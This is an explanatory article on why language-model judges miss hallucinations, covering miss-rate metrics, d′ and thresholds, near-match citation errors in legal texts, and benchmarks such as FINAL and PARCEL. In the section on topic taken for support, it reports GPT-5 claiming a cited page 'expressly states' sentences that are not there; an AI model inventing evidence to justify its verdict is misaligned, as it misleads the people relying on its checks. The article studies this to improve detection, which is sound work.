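# Reducing missed errors when language models check text for hallucinations

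## What a missed hallucination is and how misses are counted

Hallucination detection is the task of deciding whether text from a language model contains hallucinations, meaning content that is false or not supported by the source text it should be based on. The detector can be a small specialised program or a second language model, called a judge. Models now produce text much faster than anyone can read it, so judges do a growing share of this work, but they miss many errors.

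The errors that get through are often near-match errors, claims that fit the topic and most of the evidence but are wrong or unsupported in one detail. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted errors like these in legal texts. In the paper's illustration, a text cites page 105 of a court case for a point about notice, and Verma changes the page number to 112, where the case discusses remedies. The case and the area of law are still right, but the page is wrong. The models in the test could read the cited page, yet even the one that caught the most errors missed 39% of those in court opinions.

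### Truth and support

People use detectors to check two different things, whether a claim is true and whether a source text supports it. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gives the usual names for the two failures. A false claim is a factuality hallucination, whatever the input was. An output that is inconsistent with its source is a faithfulness hallucination, even if it is correct.

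A model's output can be true but unfaithful to its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the context. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced such cases on purpose by planting wrong names and places in Wikipedia texts and asking models to summarise them, rephrase them or answer questions from them. In the paper's illustration, a student's essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary corrects this to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so a teacher who read only the summary would not learn of the student's mistake.

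A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Verma reproduces a court filing's citation of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case exists and the reference is accurate, but the sentence it quotes appears nowhere in the opinion. A database lookup would pass this citation because it only checks that the case exists.

Whether text should be checked against a source or for truth depends on the job. Many business systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches documents relevant to a question and a model then answers from them. Those answers should be checked against the documents. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so a model's training data is a poor guide. Where no source text exists,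 the text can only be checked for truth.

Datasets define hallucination differently, which changes what counts as a miss. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the errors in nearly 18,000 answers from six models. The annotators marked unsupported details as hallucinations even if they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record has nothing about payment. These cases have a separate tag, so users of the dataset can leave them out. *FaithBench* (2024) has a "benign" category for additions that world knowledge or common sense supports and that a reader would accept. So a detector that passes an unsupported but true detail has missed an error by *RAGTruth*'s standard, but may be correct by *FaithBench*'s.

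*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, its answer is outdated but not a hallucination by this definition. This suits developers who want to know which fault to repair. Someone checking an answer usually cannot see the training data and needs to know whether the answer is wrong, so the broader definition, which includes false content of any origin, is more useful for detection.

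### Contradiction and addition

An output can contradict its source, which Niu and colleagues call conflict, or add to it, which they call baseless information. They grade each as evident or subtle. One of their examples of conflict is a near-match error. The retrieved passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures, and puts the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer takes the range of 20 to 32 weeks from the passage but recommends it "for the best pictures".

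One answer can contain both kinds. Yu and colleagues split an invented reply about a free trial into five claims. Two contradict the policy document: that the offer applies to all users, when only new users are eligible, and that users need no identity verification, when they do. A third, about priority email support, is an addition because the document doesn't mention it. The document supports the other two, although confirming one of them takes three separate sentences.

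Detectors can miss additions and contradictions at very different rates. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 76% of the hallucinated text in evident additions and 83% in subtle ones, but only 16% in evident contradictions and 18% in subtle ones. The paper conjectures that additions stand out because nothing like them appears in the input, whereas contradictions mostly reuse the input's material. Other detectors may differ, but a gap like this makes a single overall figure hard to trust. In the question-answering part of that test, contradictions made up under 8% of the hallucinated characters, so a detector could miss every one of them and still find more than 90% of the hallucinated text.

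The plain terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are safer than the technical ones, which different papers define differently. *FaithBench* calls a contradiction "intrinsic" and an unsupported addition "extrinsic". Bang and colleagues call both "intrinsic" and use "extrinsic" for conflict with the training data.

### Counting errors: one worked case

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a hallucination and 900 are sound. It flags 60 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. The 40 hallucinated answers it doesn't flag are misses, or false negatives. The 45 sound answers it flags are false alarms, or false positives. All the common measures come from these counts.

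| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound answers that the detector flags | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that point at a real hallucination | 60 / 105 = 57% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 58.5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 915 / 1,000 = 91.5% |
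| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and the share of sound answers left alone | (60% + 95%) / 2 = 77.5% |

The miss rate is one minus recall, so 40%. Accuracy barely reflects it. A detector that flagged nothing would be right about the 900 sound answers and score 90%, only 1.5 points below the working detector. Balanced accuracy gives that detector 50%, which is chance, and gives the same score to one that flags everything. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) both use balanced accuracy for this kind of verdict, although the second found judges with nearly equal balanced accuracy that made opposite errors.

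Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common hallucinations are. If the same detector checks 1,000 answers, 500 of them hallucinated, at the same recall and false-positive rate, it makes 300 correct flags and 25 wrong ones. Its precision is now 92% and its F1 has risen from 58.5% to 73%, although the detector hasn't changed. A precision or F1 figure from a test set with many errors therefore overstates how well the detector will perform where errors are rare.

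The number of misses also depends on what counts as one item. If a detector caught only the claim about email support in the free-trial reply, that would be a success when counting by answer, but one catch and two misses when counting by claim. Some datasets label spans, the exact stretches of text that contain errors. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which plants errors in scientific peer reviews, scores detectors on whole reviews and on single sentences, and has a separate task of marking the spans. Whatever the unit, recall is only as accurate as the labels used to compute it, and several well-known benchmarks have incomplete labels.

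### Discrimination and the threshold

Making a detector flag text more readily can raise its recall, but it will also flag more sound answers. Recall alone can't distinguish this from a real improvement in the detector's ability to tell bad text from good. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, measures that ability separately from the tendency to flag.

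The theory treats a detector as if it gave each text a level of suspicion and flagged every text above some threshold. Hallucinated texts get higher scores on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two group averages, in units of the spread within a group. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formula, which for hallucination detection reads:

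d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal bell curve. It is the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. For the worked case, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of 1.90. A detector that flags sound and hallucinated text equally often has a d′ of 0. (At exactly 0% or 100% z is infinite, so analysts adjust the counts slightly first.)

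Now suppose two engineers each change the worked detector, and each gets recall up from 60% to 80%.

| | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 45 | 57% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 1.90 |
| First change | 80 | 131 | 38% | 51% | 83% | 1.90 |
| Second change | 80 | 45 | 64% | 71% | 87.5% | 2.49 |

The first engineer has only lowered the threshold. The detector catches 20 more hallucinations and raises 86 more false alarms, but it separates good text from bad exactly as well as before. The second engineer has made the detector better at separating them. Balanced accuracy is misleading for the first change. It rises by more than five points even though discrimination is unchanged, because the original threshold was too high to maximise balanced accuracy. F1 falls. Lowering the threshold may still be what the user wants when a miss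 does far more harm than a false alarm, but it requires no new method.

Published results contain both patterns. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and counted how often 13 models refused unsafe and safe requests. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in readiness to refuse, but only 8% of that in d′. The result doesn't carry over directly to checking text, because refusing requests is a different task and three of the models were tested on no more than 30 requests each. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any report that a new prompt "catches more" if the report omits false alarms. Verma found a change that made a detector better at telling wrong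 citations from valid ones. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before its verdict, it caught 59.8% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions, up from 48.5%, while the share of valid citations that it flagged fell from 15.6% to 13.1%. A lower threshold cannot explain this result, because it would have raised both rates.

Using d′ can also reverse a ranking based on misses. Of all the models Verma tested on court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong-page citations (60.6%), but it also flagged 34.9% of valid ones, so its d′ works out to about 0.66. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest (36.5%) but flagged only 4.1% of valid ones, so its d′ is about 1.39. It was much better than GPT-4o at telling good citations from bad, but it missed more of the bad ones because it had a high threshold for flagging.

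This arithmetic assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and there is evidence against equal spreads. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability that each model gave its own answer as the score, and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The models were answering questions, not judging other text, but detectors could well have the same problem. If they do, moving the threshold alone changes the computed d′. Suppose sound texts had 0.6 times the spread of hallucinated ones. Lowering the worked detector's threshold until it flagged 14.5% of sound answers would then bring recall to 73%, not the 80% expected with equal spreads, and d′ would appear to drop from 1.90 to 1.66. Small differences in d′ between detectors with very different thresholds therefore mean little. Where a detector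 gives a score and not just a verdict, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a more robust measure because it requires no assumption about the shape of the curves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one.

### When "false negative" means the opposite

All these definitions take "hallucinated" as the positive class, meaning the class the detector is looking for. Some papers use "true statement" instead, which swaps false negatives with false positives. The best-known example is *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024), which uses "false negative problem" to describe models rejecting true statements. It tested three models on judging a statement against a passage, using a true and a false version of the statement. All three rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones (57% versus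 27% for Mistral 7B, 47% versus 22% for ChatGPT, and 26% versus 18% for GPT-4). The models were also generally more confident when they wrongly answered "False" than when they wrongly answered "True".

For someone building a detector, the 57% is a false-positive rate and the 27% is a miss rate. The paper is therefore evidence of too much flagging, although its terminology will lead readers to take it as evidence of missed hallucinations. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, uses the same terminology. It links the bias to the yes/no format of the question and finds it strongest where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

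The choice of positive class also changes the headline numbers. In the worked case, treating "sound" as the positive class raises the detector's recall from 60% to 95%, its precision from 57% to 96% and its F1 from 58.5% to 95%. Its false-positive rate becomes 40%, the same as the original miss rate, because both measure the share of hallucinations that the detector labels sound. Balanced accuracy and d′ are the same either way.

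## Why detectors accept a wrong detail on a familiar topic

Verma planted three grades of error in citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, the hardest of which was a wrong page number. For the easiest grade, Verma replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated legal document. For the middle grade, Verma used another case from the preceding paragraphs of the same opinion, so it usually dealt with a related point of law. Each model received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then assessed whether the citation supported the claim and explained its answer.

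The models accepted a wrong source more often when it was closer to the right one. On court opinions, the fourteen model configurations caught 95–100% of the unrelated cases, 74–93% of the related cases and 37–61% of the wrong pages. On briefs, they caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases and 52–83% of the wrong pages. The briefs dataset lacks the preceding paragraphs, so it has no related cases. Verma suggests that the models caught more wrong pages on briefs because briefs make narrower claims, which a wrong page fits less well, but didn't measure this.

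Another page of the same case may happen to support the claim, in which case a model is right to accept it. To check for this, three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each dataset without seeing the intended labels. On average, they agreed with those labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, although one analyst agreed only 70% of the time on briefs. The check is small, but faulty labels are unlikely to explain the result. Even if 12% of the wrong pages did support their claims and the models accepted all of those, the best recall on court opinions would rise from 61% to 69%, and the best model would still miss about three errors in ten.

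The next table shows how much weak discrimination and a high threshold each contribute to the misses. It gives three models' recall on court opinions, with d′ in brackets.

| Model | False-positive rate | Unrelated case | Related case | Wrong page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 99.2% (4.15) | 81.2% (2.62) | 36.5% (1.39) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 99.7% (3.97) | 88.5% (2.43) | 56.3% (1.39) |
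| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 99.8% (3.27) | 91.6% (1.77) | 60.6% (0.66) |

Each model has one false-positive rate for all three grades, so the drop in recall along each row means that the model discriminates less well. The models are much worse at telling a wrong page from a right one than at telling a wrong case from a right one.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same d′ on wrong pages, but Gemini catches 20 percentage points more of them because it flags more readily. Across all fourteen configurations, d′ on wrong pages ranges from 0.40 to 1.41, and Opus is within 0.02 of the top despite its low recall. GPT-4o-mini has the third-highest recall (59.5%) but the lowest d′, because it also flags 43.7% of valid citations. Lowering the flagging threshold could be a first step toward reducing Opus's misses, but no threshold would make GPT-4o-mini useful for this task.

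These d′ values for wrong pages may be somewhat too high because the false-positive rate covers all valid citations, including those that give no page. If models wrongly flag citations with pages more often than others, which is plausible because they see so little of the case, the true d′ for wrong pages is lower.

### Topic taken for support

Verma also read the explanations that GPT-5 gave for the wrong pages it accepted. In one example, an opinion quotes a case on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a rule that courts must read a company's statements in context. Verma changed the correct page number, 364, to 371, a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that isn't on page 371.

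This was typical. In roughly two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that it doesn't contain. Many of the opinions also quote the cited case word for word, which should be easy to check against the page. When GPT-5 missed an error in one of these, the quotation was absent from the page 92% of the time. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanations would have had no reason to doubt them.

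Verma concludes that the models treat a shared topic as if it were support. One of the rare misses at the easiest grade is consistent with this. The original citation was to *Wesberry v. Sanders*, on the courts' power to review congressional districts. The replacement, taken from an unrelated document, was *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a voting-rights case that happens to concern districting too. The model accepted the replacement, although the passage quotes language that *Bartlett* doesn't contain.

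GPT-5's explanations are weaker evidence than the recall figures. Verma's prompt has GPT-5 give its verdict before its explanation, so the model may have been justifying an answer it had already given. Recall falls steadily as the wrong source gets closer to the right one, and that result doesn't depend on the explanations.

Closely related cases can also cause false alarms. In a side experiment, Verma tested 27 valid citations to cases in a "distinguishing" relation, where one court explains why another case doesn't apply. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 74% of them, compared with 35% of valid citations in general, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 27%, compared with 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable, but several models seem both to miss errors involving related cases and to flag valid citations to them.

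It isn't clear where GPT-5 got the sentences it invented. One of them is the holding of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, that a plaintiff must prove age was the "but-for" cause of an employer's decision. GPT-5 gave its location as page 2355, but the correct page is 2352. The idea could have come from the claim GPT-5 was checking or from its training data. Verma's experiment can't distinguish between these two sources, but an experiment on news summaries comes closer.

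### Details that are true but not in the source

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, built a benchmark called FINAL to find out which errors models overlook. They started with 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, an older dataset of machine-written summaries with human explanations of their errors. They rewrote each explanation as a list of separate errors, added errors the original annotators had missed, and removed summaries that were almost entirely invented or too ambiguous to label. The resulting benchmark has 1,405 summaries with 2,131 errors, and about 45% of the summaries have more than one error.

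FINAL describes each error briefly in words, because highlighting text often doesn't show what is wrong with it. Suppose a summary says a company was "ordered by the police to cease operations" when the source says the police let it continue. A highlight over the whole phrase could mean that someone other than the police gave the order. A detector has to list every error it finds, and GPT-4o then matches that list to the human list. Compared with people doing the same matching, GPT-4o had a precision of 95% and a recall of 92%.

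The benchmark was difficult for the four models tested, all from 2024. With chain-of-thought prompting, recall ranged from 51% for GPT-4o to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peisakhovsky and colleagues then sorted 150 missed errors from each model into four kinds. They illustrate these with a text about the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2. In that text, the craft lands on an asteroid, which the text never names, collects samples in a "groundbreaking mission" and later returns them to Earth.

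| Kind of miss | Error in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True addition | The craft landed on Ryugu | The name is right, but the source doesn't give it |
| False addition | The craft landed on Bennu | The name is wrong, and the source doesn't give it |
| Altered detail | The craft will return the samples | In the source it has already returned them |
| Wrong combination | The samples are for groundbreaking research | The source applies "groundbreaking" to the mission |

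True additions were the most common kind of miss for all four models. Of GPT-4o's 150 misses, 102 were true additions, 17 were false additions, and 31 were of the other two kinds.

A count of misses can't show that true additions are especially hard to spot, since they may just be the most common errors in the summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on GPT-4o. The first tested whether the additions it had missed matched its existing knowledge. For each one, people used the source to write a question that the added detail would answer. In the paper's example, a summary adds the date of the first Moon walk, so the question asks for that date and the proposed answer is 20 July 1969. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether the proposed answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "correct", a measure called P(True). They averaged ten runs with the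 options in each order. The scores for true additions clustered near 1, so most of these facts were already part of GPT-4o's knowledge.

In the second test, people replaced each true addition with a similar but false one. For example, a summary that had correctly placed some protests in London now placed them in another British city. The source supported neither version. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false additions, although it had missed all the true ones they replaced.

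Part of that jump could be luck. The researchers chose errors that GPT-4o had missed once, and its answers vary between runs, so it would catch some of them on a second reading even if nothing changed. Luck probably doesn't account for most of the jump, because GPT-4o found only about half of all the errors in FINAL. The better explanation is that GPT-4o used its parametric knowledge in place of the source. It was told to list anything that the source couldn't verify, but it was partly judging whether the detail was true.

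Many test sets contain errors made by swapping a correct name or number for a wrong one. These swaps are easy to catch when the detector knows the right answer, so recall on them will overstate recall on details that are true but unsupported.

It also helps explain Verma's results. Verma changed only the citations, so the legal claims stayed as true as they were in the original opinions. The models caught nearly all the citations to unrelated cases, so truth alone can't be enough to get a claim accepted. They mostly went wrong when the source was also on the right topic. A claim's truth and its closeness in topic to the source both give a detector reason to accept it, but neither shows that the source supports the claim.

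A detector that accepts "Ryugu" does no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether a summary is true, but the same behavior is risky with material like the subscription plans that Yu and colleagues describe.

### Do judges score by what they believe?

If judges rely on what they know, they might also rate a whole text more leniently when they believe the data behind it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found only weak signs of this. They collected local facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia and made two altered versions: a counterfactual one with other real names and dates swapped in, and a fictional one with invented names. Nine models turned the data into sentences, and a judge scored each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its data.

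People scored 648 of the same outputs. The main judge, Kimi K3, scored higher than the human raters by 0.35 points on factual data, 0.25 on fictional data and 0.16 on counterfactual data. The 0.19-point difference between factual and counterfactual data is small, but FINAL would lead one to expect a judge to give true statements higher scores than people do.

Belief doesn't seem to be the cause, though. Kochelka and colleagues also asked Kimi to classify each sentence as factual, fictional or counterfactual. Compared with people, Kimi was more lenient on the sentences it called counterfactual, scoring them 0.28 points higher than people did, versus only about 0.05 points higher for those it called factual.

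This doesn't contradict the result from FINAL, because the judges in this test knew too little for their knowledge to override the source. Kimi labelled 44% of the factual sentences counterfactual, and another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, labelled 45% of the counterfactual ones factual. The faults also differed, since many of the low scores went to small models that wrote in the wrong language or copied out the raw data, not to texts with a well-known fact added. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can miss an individual unsupported detail because it knows the detail is true, but there is little sign that judges are more lenient with a whole text because they believe it.

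### Missing support is harder to see than contradiction

A detector can catch a contradiction by finding a passage in the source that conflicts with the claim. An unsupported addition may conflict with nothing, so the detector has to check the whole source to conclude that nothing supports it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, compared the two kinds of error with the PARCEL benchmark. They had a language model write short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The model then distorted the claims with the full decision in view, so that each distorted claim kept to the topic and vocabulary of the case. Of the 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter add something that it doesn't contain.

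Seven models read each decision in full and labelled the claims. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the unsupported additions as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradictions. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 48.8% of the additions, and excluding it narrows the gap to 9.9% versus 4.3%. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no gap (3.7% and 3.4%), but Demir and Canbaz had also used it to collect the real claims that served as examples for the rest, so the benchmark may suit it unusually well.

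The hardest additions were "phantom citations", which cite a relevant precedent that the decision never mentions. The models labelled 72% of these correctly on average, and Llama only 24%. Among the contradictions, the models did best when the distorted claim reversed an outcome (96%) or removed a condition (97%). They did worst when it attributed the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or the reverse (86%). Like the wrong combinations in FINAL, such a claim wrongly links details that each appear in the source.

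PARCEL seems to conflict with *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, whose span detector found most of the unsupported additions but few of the contradictions. This is probably because Demir and Canbaz had their additions written to blend in with the decision. The comparison is rough because the two studies used very different detectors, but it suggests that how well an addition fits its source matters more for detection than whether the error is an addition or a contradiction.

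PARCEL also has cases where models seem to have relied on their own knowledge instead of the source. Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision doesn't use those words. It only cites section 600 (2) (a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Many models accepted the claim, presumably because they had learned in training what the section covers.

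People could disagree about whether that is a real miss. The claim is unsupported by the text under PARCEL's strict rule, but a lawyer would probably accept it, and *FaithBench* might class it as benign. The models' other errors on PARCEL could include more cases like this, since the labels come from how each claim was created.

### Two analogies

Research in psychology and on the internals of language models offers two possible explanations for why detectors accept a wrong detail that closely resembles the right one. Neither explanation comes from experiments on detectors, so both are analogies.

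When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review the research, which began with experiments by Erickson and Mattson in 1981. Participants in those experiments knew the relevant facts and knew that some questions would be faulty, but they still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. The illusion depends on how close the wrong name is to the right one, and it disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses". *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a similar effect with a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually take the question as valid, though they know he was a jazz musician.

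A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of them fit. *The Moses illusion* describes a two-pass version that Park and Reder proposed in 2003. A quick first pass checks for a possible mismatch, and a careful second pass looks for the wrong word only if the first pass finds one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water, so the first pass finds no mismatch and the second never happens. If detectors worked similarly, they would catch unrelated cases and accept wrong pages, which is the pattern Verma found.

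Lack of effort explains little of the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people in all, using multiple-choice questions that always included "can't say" as an option. In the first, 98 students chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions and, wrongly, for 11% of the sound ones. GPT-4.1's figures on Verma's wrong pages are almost the same (38% and 11%), surely by coincidence. Later experiments paid people for correct answers, which weakened the illusion only slightly.

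*Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* reports that printing questions in a hard-to-read font helped people catch the faulty ones but made them answer fewer of the sound ones correctly. The font made people less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether or not that answer was right. In a detector, this would be like lowering the threshold for flagging errors. Verma's stricter prompt, which told models to check the cited page itself, likewise raised both recall and false alarms.

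The analogy is limited because people who answer the Moses question rely on memory, whereas Verma's models were given the cited page. The illusion is closer to checking whether text is true without a source, where knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee using it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that language models have this problem too: they gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions they could answer correctly.

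The second analogy comes from research on how models recognise names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied two small Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features were active almost only for names the model could state correct facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't. The same features responded to names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name one.

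These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it refused to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

All of this evidence concerns answering questions, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test models that check text. If detectors use a similar signal, a garbled name such as "Turquoise Submarine" would register as unknown, which might lead the detector to flag it. The signal would not help with a famous name in the wrong place, such as Moses on the ark, because it reflects whether the model recognises the name, not whether the name belongs in the sentence. Researchers could test this by measuring the features while a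 model judges near-match errors, then altering the features to see whether the model's verdicts change.

### Sorting one's own misses

Anyone can sort their own detector's misses by cause without looking inside the model. Besides the kinds of miss in FINAL, the categories need to include misses where the detector accepted a claim because it matched the source's topic, and a simpler kind where the detector never saw the relevant part of the source. False additions don't need a separate category because the tests for missing evidence and for topic cover them. Each test below reruns the detector with one thing changed.

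| Kind of miss | Quick test | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not shown | Add the passage that settles the claim. If the detector now flags the error, it lacked the evidence. | Change what source text the detector gets |
| True but unsupported | Replace the detail with a false one of the same type. If the detector flags only the false version, it is judging truth. | Ask where the source supports each detail, not whether the text is correct |
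| Detail altered | Give the detector only the sentence with the error and the matching source passage. If it now flags the error, the longer text was the problem. | Check shorter pieces; if the detector still misses the error, add contrasting examples or train on them |
| Facts wrongly combined | Check each fact alone, then the sentence that joins them. If all of them pass, the detector is overlooking the link. | Check who did what to whom, and use examples that differ only in the link |
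| Topic taken for support | Swap the source passage for another on the same topic that doesn't bear on the claim. If the detector still accepts the claim, the topic was enough. | Require an exact quotation from the source and confirm it with a text search |

Before running any tests, a person should reread each miss and remove those where the label is wrong or where a reasonable reader would accept the claim, as with the traffic law in PARCEL. The test for missing evidence should come first, because the other tests mean little if the detector never had the relevant passage.

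For example, if a detector accepts "landed on Ryugu" in the Hayabusa2 summary, the evaluator first confirms that the detector had the whole source text, then changes "Ryugu" to "Bennu". If the detector flags "Bennu", the evaluator classes the original miss as a true but unsupported detail. If it accepts "Bennu" too, it may lack information about which asteroid the craft visited, or it may accept any asteroid in a text about a landing on one. To help decide between these explanations, the evaluator can replace the source with a different article about asteroid missions that doesn't mention this landing. A detector that still accepts the summary uses at most the source's topic.

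Tests can point to both the detector's knowledge and the topic as causes of the same miss, as they probably would for a famous court case. To separate the two, the evaluator can replace the names in the claim and the source with the same invented ones, so that the detector has no facts to recall. If the detector still accepts the unsupported claim, the topic is the more likely cause. If it now flags the claim, its knowledge was probably the cause. The same change would help to show where GPT-5's invented quotations came from.

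These tests need two controls. The first is to rerun each miss several times unchanged, because the detector will catch some by chance. A test counts as positive only if the change does clearly better than these reruns. The second is to make the same kind of change to sound texts. If adding a passage or shortening the text also makes the detector flag sound claims more often, the change has partly just lowered the detector's threshold.

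Besides counting misses, the evaluator should also calculate a miss rate for each kind of error, which requires sorting the caught errors as well as the missed ones. If true additions make up 70% of a detector's misses but also 70% of all the errors in the test set, the detector misses them no more often than other errors, and a remedy aimed at them has no special advantage.

If the detector gives scores, the evaluator should check how the missed errors scored before trying any remedy. If most scored just below the threshold and few correct texts scored that high, the detector already separates errors from correct texts, and lowering the threshold will catch those errors with few false alarms.

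## Choosing what source text the detector sees

Some errors are impossible to catch without the source, however capable the detector is. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho give an example from *RAGTruth*. A user wanted to know how much people pay, on average, to build a second storey onto their home. The search step returned three passages, but the model replied that they didn't give enough information to work this out. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

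If the passages had contained no prices, the same reply would have been correct, and a judge that doesn't see the passages would have received the same text. If it flags that text 30% of the time, its recall is 30% when the passages contain prices and its false-positive rate is 30% when they don't, so its d′ for this error is 0. A different threshold would change the 30% but not the d′. The data-processing inequality from information theory generalizes this argument. No processing of a signal can recover information that the signal doesn't carry. The judge can also draw on its own knowledge, but knowing what building work usually costs doesn't reveal what these three passages contain.

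Some errors leave traces in the text itself, such as an implausible number, so a judge without the source can do a little better than chance. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source adds by running judges on seven public datasets, keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same and varying only what the judge saw. One dataset, LLM-AggreFact, combines eleven older ones and has human labels for whether a document supports each claim. On 1,100 of its claims, three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 without the document did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token.

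The document improved discrimination. Gemini's false-positive rate fell from 43% to 15%, and its recall rose from about 58% to 74%, as inferred from its balanced accuracy. Its calculated d′ rose from about 0.4 to 1.7.

The source doesn't always reduce misses, though. On FRANK, a dataset of news summaries with a label for each sentence, Gemini without the article caught 93% of the wrong sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences but caught fewer of the wrong ones, 84%. If we counted only misses, the article would seem to have made Gemini worse. In translations from English into German and Russian, adding the source sentence lowered recall by 7 and 11 points. On summaries of long documents, the source barely helped, raising balanced accuracy from 68.9% to 70.0%.

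Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. The advantage of having the source mostly held up, but most predictions about exact quantities failed. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm their dates. Many of the more detailed results below come from a single run with one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

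### A wrong source raises recall too

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the judge needed the right source or just any source. On *RAGTruth*'s question-answering task, they gave it a source of about the same length from a different question.

| Source given to the judge | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| Right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

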